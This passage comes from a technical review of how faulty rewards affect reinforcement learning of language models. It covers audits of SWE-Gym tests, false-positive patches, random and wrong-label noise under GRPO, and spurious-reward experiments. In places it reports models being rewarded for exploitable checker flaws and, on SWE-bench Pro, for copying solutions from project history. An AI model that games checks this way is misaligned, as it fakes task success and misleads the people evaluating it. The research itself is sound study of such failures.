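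The kind of problem may matter as much. Most MBPP errors concern a single exercise, so a model that learns to treat an empty expression as unbalanced will not do worse elsewhere. A model that learns to write brute-force programs will do so on almost every contest problem, and stricter tests will reject them. Model size is the least certain factor, because nobody seems to have trained a small and a large model on the same problems with the same two test suites. The MBPP result is best read as applying to short exercises, small models and short runs.

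### Tests from real software projects

Coding agents, models that edit files and run commands, train on larger tasks. SWE-Gym contains 2,438 such tasks from public Python projects. Each task consists of a past version of a project, an issue (a written bug report or request for a change), and tests from the change that resolved the issue. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. It writes a patch (a set of edits) and earns the reward only if the tests pass.

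Datasets like SWE-Gym usually include a task after checking only that its tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix. This shows that a program can earn the reward, but not that other correct fixes would pass or that wrong ones would fail.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym in October 2026 with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model examined every assertion (a condition that a test checks) and flagged any that might reject a correct fix. For each flagged assertion, an agent wrote a witness, which is a patch that follows the issue but differs from the original fix in the suspicious detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected the witness and the model that wrote the witness judged it a reasonable reading of the issue.

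One example is a task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist raises no error in Moto, whereas Amazon's service raises ResourceNotFoundException. The hidden test requires that error and an exact message, which the issue never gives. Both models' witnesses raised the right error but not the required message, and the tests rejected them. Qwen3.5-9B (2026), which Zhang and colleagues later trained, solved this task in none of eight attempts. When they added one sentence stating the required message, it solved the task in seven of eight.

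Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions were judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects valid fixes. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour the issue does not ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Running a witness proves that a test depends on a detail, but deciding whether the issue left that detail open takes judgment and is sometimes hard. In a task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the issue describes a fault with arrays that have no dimensions, and the test also tries a plain integer. One model held that integers go beyond the issue. The other pointed out that the issue names the underlying cause and demonstrates it on an integer. Both positions are defensible. Both models confirmed most of the verdicts, 963 of 1,091.

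Two of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts. Both found that the issue and code left the detail open in all 8 flagged assertions from tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved, but in only 25 of 37 from tasks that it sometimes solved. The audit is therefore less reliable for assertions from tasks that the model sometimes solved, which are the ones that affect training. Of 30 assertions that the models had not flagged, one researcher found three faulty and the other found one, so the models missed few faulty assertions.

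### Why the most faulty tasks do the least harm

Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by letting the untrained Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task eight times. They then sampled a training set of 512 original tasks, 77 that the model never solved and 435 that it solved at least once but not every time. Tests that reject valid fixes affected 74% of the never-solved tasks and 20% of the sometimes-solved ones. Including tasks that the researchers could repair by adding to the issue raises these shares to 83% and 28%. Independent human labels for SWE-Gym show a similar gap, 61% against 21%.

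Many developers try to fix this by dropping tasks that a strong model never solves. For *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated their own contest problems and removed the 36.9% on which GPT-5 passed no tests, assuming that such a capable model fails completely only when a problem is ambiguous or incomplete. *AceReason-Nemotron* likewise dropped the coding problems that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts.

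The trouble is that GRPO already ignores most of these tasks, because a group of eight failures contributes nothing to the update. A group carries gradient, meaning that its rewards can change the model, only if some patches pass and others fail. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, this happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

During training, the model earned the reward in 0.8% of its attempts at the faulty never-solved tasks. By the formula, about 6% of groups would be mixed at that rate, compared with 99% for a task that the model solves in half its attempts.

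The training records agree. Zhang and colleagues trained the model three times on the original tasks, for 3,840 groups in all, and 2,365 of the groups carried gradient:

| Faulty tasks in the original set | Number of tasks | Share of all groups | Groups that carried gradient | Share of all gradient-carrying groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 11.1% | 21 | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 16.6% | 461 | 19.5% |

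Among faulty tasks, about 5% of the groups for tasks the model never solved carried gradient, compared with 72% for tasks it sometimes solved. Dropping every never-solved task would remove 57 of the 142 faulty tasks (40%) but only 21 of the 482 gradient-carrying groups from faulty tasks (4%). This filter saves computing time because the model no longer attempts tasks it cannot be rewarded for, but it leaves nearly all the misleading updates in place. The 19.5% figure is probably somewhat too high, judging by the human check. Counting only verdicts that both models confirmed lowers it to 12.2%.

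A task from pandas, a data-analysis library, is to discourage one way of passing data to a function. The issue doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test only accepts the project's own warning, word for word. In one group of eight patches, all added a warning. Two reproduced the project's sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore pushed the model towards the project's exact sentence and away from four patches that had done what the issue required. A model that can write that sentence without being shown it probably saw the later version of pandas in its pretraining data, so the test may have been rewarding contamination.

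Never-solved tasks occasionally mislead the model as well. A second Moto task asks for one function to return its results in pages, but its test requires the same change in another function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test of the second function, and the only patch that changed that function was also the only one that earned the reward. Zhang and colleagues computed advantages by only subtracting the group's mean reward, so this patch got +0.875 and each of the other seven in its group got −0.125. Training on this task could therefore only teach the model to do more than the issue asks.

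The researchers removed the flagged assertions from 20 of the faulty sometimes-solved tasks and reran the remaining tests on patches that had received no reward. About 30% of these patches now passed. Of the 49 gradient-carrying groups, 26 contained at least one such patch, so training on those groups had pushed the model away from a patch whose only known fault was failing the flagged assertions.

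A filter based on success rates also gives little information about the tasks it keeps. Wu and colleagues had people check 150 random tasks from the data they used for the earlier, imitation phase of training. They found 90.0% of the tasks well defined, but only 87.3% of the stored test results correct. The stored results came from a majority vote among programs written by several language models, so a mistake the models share can be stored as the correct result.

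### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the audit makes a difference to the trained model. They built four training sets of 512 tasks each. One is the original set. The filtered set replaces the 77 never-solved tasks with further sometimes-solved ones. The audited set contains only tasks that passed the audit, 42 of them after an addition to the issue, with about the same difficulty as the original set. The last is the audited set with extra tests against false positives. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set three times, for 80 steps of 16 tasks, and scored it on two benchmarks that share no projects with the training tasks. The figures are the percentage of attempts that solved the task, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

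| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 (638 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 |
| Filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |

The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than the model trained on the original tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks did not improve on the untrained model. With three runs per set, the results for the two sets overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks (5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points against 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5). This is decent evidence that auditing the tasks helped, though the size of the effect is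 uncertain.

The evidence that filtering does not help is weaker. Training on the filtered set produced an average gain of 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set, but this was due to one poor run, without which the average is 2.3. The researchers had also already cut the share of never-solved tasks from 54% in the pool to 15% in the original set. A filter could help much more on a raw collection, where more than half the attempts might go to tasks with no reward.

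The difference appeared late in training. On 100 development tasks, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the model trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues used these development tasks to pick the best version of each model, so the table shows the model trained on the original tasks near its peak. A developer who trained to the end and used the final versions would probably have seen a larger difference.

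The audited set improved training in two ways, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. It had fewer groups that penalized valid patches, and a correct patch could solve its never-solved tasks. These tasks supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set and none in the filtered set.

### Wrong patches that pass

To find false positives, Zhang and colleagues asked the two models to label patches that had passed the tests on audited tasks. When both labeled a patch wrong, they looked for a counterexample, a script that gives the same output on the original code and the developers' fix but a different output on the patch. Such a script shows that the patch broke something that used to work. In one pandas task, a patch passed every test but ignored one of the function's options.

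Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 484 (26.1%) had a confirmed counterexample. This is a lower bound, because the method catches only broken behaviour and misses incomplete fixes. Another 37.3% were undetermined. False positives were about as common on easy tasks as on hard ones, unlike rejections of valid fixes.

The researchers turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests on 143 of the 512 tasks to make the fourth training set. On those 143 tasks, training reward fell by about 13 points. Stricter tests lower the reward for the same patches, so this drop need not mean that the model changed. When the researchers used the new tests to rescore patches from two earlier runs on the audited set, the reward fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model from those earlier runs. On the benchmarks, the difference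 between the two training sets was −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, which is within the variation between runs.

This resembles the MBPP result, but it is a weak test of whether false positives matter. The new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of training patches, so the model still earned rewards for most of them. The researchers added no tests for 81 tasks with known false positives. In most of these tasks, the developers' patch was the only correct one that passed, so the researchers had no other correct patch to check that a new test was fair. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them might not score higher. Zhang and colleagues mention a study, Arctic-SWE, that reported gains from stronger tests, in single runs on 4,889 tasks whose tests it had found too loose.

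### The benchmarks have the same faults

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro also take their tasks and tests from the history of software projects, so measuring a training gain with them relies on the same kind of tests that the SWE-Gym audit found faulty.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, created partly to drop tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support for it because of contamination and faulty tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's audit found tests that reject valid fixes in most of the Verified tasks that models often fail. Faulty tests were concentrated among the tasks that look hardest, as in SWE-Gym, even though people had checked the Verified tasks.

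OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks include human-written requirements meant to fill gaps in the issues. In July 2026 OpenAI audited that benchmark too, found about 30% of its tasks broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the broken tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of those tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, so models that passed about 587 must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some broken tasks may be easier than they should be. But passing a test that checks for an unstated detail takes a lucky guess or knowledge of the original fix, and The Decoder reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had caught some models copying solutions from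 a project's recorded history. Zhang and colleagues prevented this in their audit by cutting off each project's history at the point where the task begins.

They scored their models on a later, cleaned version of SWE-bench Pro and assume that any remaining errors affect all their training sets alike. But a model rewarded for guessing unstated details could do better on a benchmark that also requires them. This bias would favour the original tasks, so the advantage of the audited tasks would look smaller than it is.

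## What random and repeated label errors do to learning

Random errors, in which chance alone decides whether a response gets the wrong reward, are the simplest to analyse. They do less harm than their number suggests, and one line of algebra shows why.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward that a response deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward it gets. Suppose that a wrong response gets 1 with probability $p$ (the false-positive rate) and a correct response gets 0 with probability $q$ (the false-negative rate), whatever else the response contains. A correct response then earns $1-q$ on average and a wrong one earns $p$. Gupta and Joshi write both cases as one formula:

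$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*]=p+(1-p-q)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the true reward multiplied by $J=1-p-q$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

With $p=0.1$ and $q=0.3$, $J$ is 0.6. In the marble group, which had five right responses and three wrong ones, the right responses earn 0.7 on average and the wrong ones 0.1, for a group average of 0.475. A right response is 0.225 above that average and a wrong one 0.375 below. With a perfect checker the distances are 0.375 and 0.625, so the errors multiply both distances by 0.6 without changing their direction.

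| False-positive rate $p$ | False-negative rate $q$ | Average reward if correct | Average reward if wrong | $J$ | Effect on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Full signal |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Weaker signal |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Very weak signal |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Training favours wrong responses |

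At $J=0$ the reward contains no information about correctness. This happens whenever the checker accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate, whether that rate is 10% or 50%. When $J$ is negative, a wrong response is more likely to earn the reward than a right one.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is $J/\sigma$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to model a whole training run. In their simplest case the model has one right and one wrong way to answer a problem, and the share $b$ of wrong responses changes over time as

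$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If $J$ is positive, $b$ falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, it stays put, and if $J$ is negative, it rises towards 1. In the marble example $\sigma$ is 0.499 with the errors and 0.484 without, so $J/\sigma$ drops from 2.07 to 1.20 and learning runs at 58% of its normal speed.

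Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final performance. This holds for small updates and unlimited training, and only if the model sometimes answers correctly at the start, because training can't reinforce a response that never appears. It also requires training without the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty for drifting from the original model. Gupta and Joshi note that with this penalty, the same equations predict a final performance that depends on $J$.

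The delay can also be long. If the checker never rejects a correct response, doubling the length of an already long run cuts the remaining share of wrong responses to about a quarter. With any false negatives, doubling it only halves that share. Late in training nearly all responses are right, and a wrong one stands out only if every other response is rewarded.

### Experiments with random errors

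Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model, to write Python programs with GRPO while randomly reversing some rewards. After two passes through the data, accuracy on new problems had risen when $J$ was positive and fallen when it was negative, as the theory predicted.

The final scores differed, however. At $J=0.3$, Gupta and Joshi report 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Two passes may have been too few for the slower runs to catch up.

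$J$ was the same, so it can't explain the difference between 16.0 and 14.6, but the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, may. Suppose that 80% of responses are wrong. Both $p=0.6$, $q=0.1$ and $p=0.1$, $q=0.6$ give $J=0.3$, but $J/\sigma$ is 0.63 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. When most responses are wrong, a high false-positive rate makes the rewards vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness, and the gap in average reward between correct and wrong responses is small by comparison.

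Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported the best-known result on random errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, sampling four responses per question. They reversed the rewards of all four responses for a randomly chosen subset of the questions. A flip rate of 40% therefore means $p=q=0.4$ and $J=0.2$.

The model began at about 5% on MATH-500. Its best score during training was 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped and 75.85% with none. Training failed at 50%, where $J$ is zero. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also learned despite 40% flips, though more slowly.

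Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score fell to 0 at a flip rate of 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also kept its score well below those of the Qwen models with clean rewards. PPO may have made the problem worse. If all four responses to a question with flipped rewards are wrong, PPO can make all four more likely, whereas GRPO would not update on that group. A weak model produces many groups in which every response is wrong.

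Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 8B (2025) on 374 MBPP programming exercises with 16 programs each, and set the reward to the share of three tests that a program passed. In the main series they reversed the results of a whole group at once. This turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. If it happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is

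$$(1-f)A+f(-A)=(1-2f)A$$

Each score below is the average of the best rewards from three to six runs, measured on 90 validation exercises with correct test results. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | $J$ | Best validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

With up to 20% label noise, the drop in performance is too small to distinguish from variation between runs, although the intervals also allow a drop of two points or more. At 40% noise, the errors made the model less reliable but did not reduce the share of exercises it could solve. It passed all the tests in 76% of attempts, down from 81% without noise, and solved 89% of the exercises at least once in 16 attempts, the same as without noise.

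The model that gained at 50% still had some useful signal to learn from. A response without a properly marked block of code always got −0.25, because the researchers never reversed this penalty. Training could therefore still teach the model to present its code correctly, which many early responses failed to do.

Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the results of single programs did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score for Qwen3 8B was 0.864 with single reversals and 0.891 with group reversals. The same was true of GLM4 9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (0.866 against 0.900). These results contradict Lv and colleagues, who had argued that reversing the rewards of single responses hardly counts as noise because it only makes useful rewards rarer. Some of the settings had only one or two runs, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests a reason why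 single reversals would do more harm.

When all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping all their rewards from one to zero causes no update, because the rewards are still equal. If each reward instead flips independently with probability 10%, at least one changes in 57% of such groups. When exactly one changes, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.646 and the other seven get +0.378 each. The resulting updates cancel out over many groups, but each is large, and they become more common as the model improves and more of its groups are uniform.

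Two kinds of group error with the same rates can produce advantages with different variance. Plesner and colleagues also tried separate draws for false negatives and false positives. If each has probability 10%, the group's advantages are unchanged 81% of the time, reversed 1% of the time and zero 18% of the time. With the single draw, they are unchanged 90% of the time and reversed 10% of the time. The average is $0.8A$ in both cases, but the variance is half as large with separate draws.

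Real checker errors are partly correlated within a group. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin, who measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, though some of that correlation may come from the difficulty of the problem.

### A wrong reference repeats its error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or on what the response says. A wrong reference causes systematic errors because whether it rewards a response depends entirely on the response's answer.

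Suppose again that the key for the marble problem lists 1/2 instead of 1/3. This time, five of the eight responses end in 1/3, two end in 1/2, and one ends in 2/3, the probability of a marble that isn't red. Only two responses match the key, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The two matching responses get 0.75/0.433 = +1.732, and each of the five correct ones gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.577.

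| Response ends in | Number of responses | Advantage if the key says 1/3 | If it says 1/2 | If it says 7/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (correct) | 5 | +0.775 | −0.577 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | −1.291 | +1.732 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1 | −1.291 | −0.577 | 0 |

If the answer key wrongly gives 7/10 and none of the model's answers match it, there is no update. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a label inactive, and calls a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it. An inactive label wastes the computing time spent on the problem, while an active one trains the model towards the mistake.

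With 1/2 as the key, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts two of the three wrong ones. For this problem $q$ is 1, $p$ is 2/3 and $J$ is −2/3, even if $J$ is high for the dataset as a whole. If random errors reverse the rewards on 10% of visits to a problem, about nine of every ten updates go in the right direction. With a wrong key, all ten go in the wrong direction. Each of these updates also makes 1/2 more common, so the next group is likely to contain more matching responses. If every response in the group eventually gives 1/2, the updates stop and the training records show the problem as solved every time.

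None of the flip experiments tested this. Lv and colleagues plot 150 training steps, which cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions, so the model trained on each question no more than once. Plesner and colleagues revisited each exercise about 33 times, but made a new random draw each time. These results support the claim that training can withstand a lot of random error, but provide little evidence about a dataset in which 20% of the stored answers are wrong.

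Wrong keys have one advantage over random errors at the same rate. Random flips weaken the signal on every problem, whereas wrong keys leave it at full strength on the correctly labelled ones. The outcome then depends on whether what the model learns there carries over to the mislabelled problems. Yang and colleagues derive a rough threshold for the share of active wrong labels that training can withstand early on:

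$$\rho_c=\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly an update on a correctly labelled problem also raises the probability of the right answer on a mislabelled one. If the advantages are equal in size, the threshold is 50% when $\gamma$ is 1, 33% when it is 0.5, and 9% when it is 0.1. The derivation assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the stored wrong one, as in the marble group. Nobody knows $\gamma$ in advance, so the formula explains why the threshold exists, but developers can't use it to predict the threshold's value.

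Yang and colleagues (2025) compared inactive and active wrong labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 problems from the DAPO mathematics set, after making some of the stored answers wrong. Inactive labels were strings that the model was very unlikely to write, and active labels were wrong answers that the model itself was giving during training. The untrained model averaged 24.8% over six mathematics tests. With 10% wrong labels, the trained model scored 44.5% if they were inactive and 38.2% if they were active. With 90% wrong labels, it scored 36.2% if they were inactive and 21.7% if they were active, which was worse than the untrained model.

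Between these extremes, the mathematics scores were within two points of each other. The damage was clearer on general-science and academic questions. When half the labels were wrong, the model scored 57.2% on these questions if the wrong labels were inactive and 49.1% if they were active. The 36.2% is also odd, because only 80 problems had usable answers. Very few correct references were apparently enough to produce most of the gain over the untrained model.

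Checkers can also make the same error across many problems. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can determine the right answer exactly. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers written with a common type of formula markup. The model stopped using the markup and then learned normally, so the error mainly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese. Random errors also mostly delayed learning, though Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo's final performance was lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

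False positives that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random errors. If a checker accepts wrong answers that share a recognisable feature, training reinforces that feature on every problem, and the checker's error rate grows during training. Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy stall in some such runs and fall to almost zero in others. Some of the collapses came from errors that were rare at the start, so measuring a checker's error rate before training is not enough to predict the result.

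### Correcting for known error rates

If $p$ and $q$ are known, it is possible to construct a reward that is right on average. Solving the formula for the expected reward gives

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-p}{1-p-q}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $q=0.3$, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.5 and a reward of 0 to −0.167. A correct response then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0, which match the true rewards.

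In GRPO, correcting the rewards has no effect on its own, because the correction shifts and scales all the rewards in a group alike and leaves the advantages unchanged. The methods of Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, therefore correct the advantages instead. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in the learning rate. If $J$ is 0.2, for example, dividing by $J$ makes every advantage five times larger, including those that have the wrong sign by chance, so the correction can restore lost speed but can't recover lost information.

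Another version needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, training with this version gave a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without a correction. With real checkers, the gains over an ordinary rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with learned reward models, after estimating the error rates on a labelled sample.

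The training setup affects how many points a correction can recover. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, but the runs used a fixed training time and the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty, without clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points.

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. With wrong references, it also depends on the problem. The checker rejects every correct response to the mislabelled marble problem but may reject none on the next problem. Average error rates for the whole dataset are wrong for both problems, and a correction based on them enlarges the harmful updates along with the useful ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on answers that researchers had confirmed to be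 wrong, even when it was given the true error rates.

### Replacing suspect labels during training

Yang and colleagues try to repair the labels. They noticed that early in training the model improved about as fast on mislabelled problems as on correctly labelled ones, and that a gap opened only later. So during that early period, the model's most common answer to a mislabelled problem is increasingly likely to be right, even though the checker rejects it.

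Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the most common answer to each problem, and its share of the responses, on every pass through the data. After about five passes it replaces the stored answer with the current most common one if two conditions hold:

- The share of the most common answer has been rising. The researchers fit a straight line to the shares and require a slope above a threshold, which worked best at 0.05 per pass.
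- The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common over the whole history of the problem.

Suppose the answer key for the marble problem is 1/2. As the model learns from other problems, it answers 1/3 in 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 of its eight responses over five passes. The share of responses with that answer rises from 0.625 to 0.875, with a slope of 0.0625 per pass, so the method changes the key to 1/3. If the share stayed at 0.625, the slope would be zero and the wrong key would remain.

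The table gives the average score on the six mathematics tests, in per cent, for Qwen3-4B-Base with and without refinement:

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO alone | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO alone | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
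| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement helped in every row, by 3.6 points on average for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. The individual gains vary widely (1.7 points at 30% active labels and 6.4 at 50%), which suggests that variation between runs accounts for some of them. With 4,000 problems and half the labels wrong, the gains were similar, at 5.6 points for inactive labels and 3.6 for active ones. In the run with 50% active labels, more than 90% of the answers the method selected were correct, and removing either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 points.

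A simpler alternative is to discard the stored answers and reward agreement with the majority. With half the labels wrong, this scored 36.9%, slightly more than GRPO on either kind of wrong label, so the stored answers gave no measurable benefit at that error rate without refinement.

The method depends on the right answer becoming dominant before training on the wrong key suppresses it. If 1/2 takes over on the marble problem, its share rises steadily and it becomes the most common answer over the problem's history, so the wrong answer meets both conditions. The method could also replace a correct key if the model grows steadily more confident in its own wrong answer. It also needs several passes through the data to build up a history. That takes little compute with 800 problems, but a run like the one by Lv and colleagues, whose gains ended before the model had seen half of the questions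 once, would have no history to use.

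## Experiments with random, format-only and incorrect rewards

When $J$ is zero, learning should stop, as it did in the experiments of Lv and colleagues. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) decided each reward by a coin toss, which also makes $J$ zero, and the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B still rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. When they rewarded only answers they believed to be wrong, the score rose to 73.5%.

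### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on problems from DeepScaleR. Each of the 300 steps used 64 problems with 16 responses each, and a run took about a day on eight graphics processors. They kept clipping, with the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, and left out the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty. They then swapped the reward between runs:

- **Ground truth.** A response earns 1 if its answer matches the DeepScaleR reference, as in ordinary RLVR.
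- **Majority vote.** Before training, the model answers each problem 64 times. Its most common answer becomes the label for that problem, right or wrong, and stays fixed.
- **Format.** A response earns 1 if it contains a box with anything in it. The standard instruction for Qwen2.5-Math tells the model to put its final answer in a box.
- **Random.** Each response earns 1 with a fixed probability, 0.5 in the main runs.
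- **Incorrect label.** The labels come from the same majority vote, but the researchers keep only the problems where the label is wrong according to the reference. A response earns 1 for matching the wrong label.

The incorrect-label run differs from the others in its problems as well as its reward. It uses only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and these are presumably harder than average.

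Suppose the untrained model usually gets the marble problem wrong, so that 1/2 is the most common of its 64 answers. In a group of eight, four responses put 1/2 in the box, three put the correct 1/3 in it, and one breaks off without a box. The advantages are:

| Reward | Four responses with 1/2 | Three responses with 1/3 (correct) | One response without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | −0.775 | +1.291 | −0.775 |
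| Majority vote | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect label | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Format | +0.378 | +0.378 | −2.646 |
| Random | by chance | by chance | by chance |

The majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards are the same when the majority answer is wrong. The only difference is that majority-vote training also includes problems where the majority answer is right.

The rewards also differ in how closely they track correctness. On MATH-500, 78.9% of the untrained model's responses contained a readable answer, and 49.4% of all responses were correct. A format reward would have accepted every correct response and about 58% of the wrong ones (29.5 out of 50.6), so $J$ would start at roughly 0.42 and fall to zero only when every response has a boxed answer. For the incorrect-label reward, $J$ is negative if the labels are in fact wrong. The random reward is the only one of the five with $J=0$ throughout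 training.

### Gains on old and new tests

All five rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. The table gives its MATH-500 scores in per cent and its gains, in percentage points, on MATH-500 after 300 steps and on AIME 2024.

| Reward | MATH-500 after 150 steps | MATH-500 after 300 steps | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 | – |
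| Incorrect label | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Whether the format or the random reward does better depends on when training stops. The format reward was ahead after 150 steps but well behind after 300, having lost about eight points in between. The published figures also changed. In May 2025 Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, listed gains of 19.8 points for format and 15.8 for random in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote an abstract with 16.4 for format and 21.4 for random. Every version ranked ground truth first and reported large gains from spurious rewards, but the exact size of each gain deserves little weight.

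Ground truth beat the random reward by only 7.7 points on MATH-500, about a quarter of the total gain from ground truth. Shao and colleagues report the same three gains for AMC as for MATH-500 (13.8, 24.1 and 21.4), probably because of a copying error. Their AMC curves are better evidence and show a similar pattern. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B responded more weakly to the random reward, improving only after about 100 steps and gaining 4.9 points on AMC.

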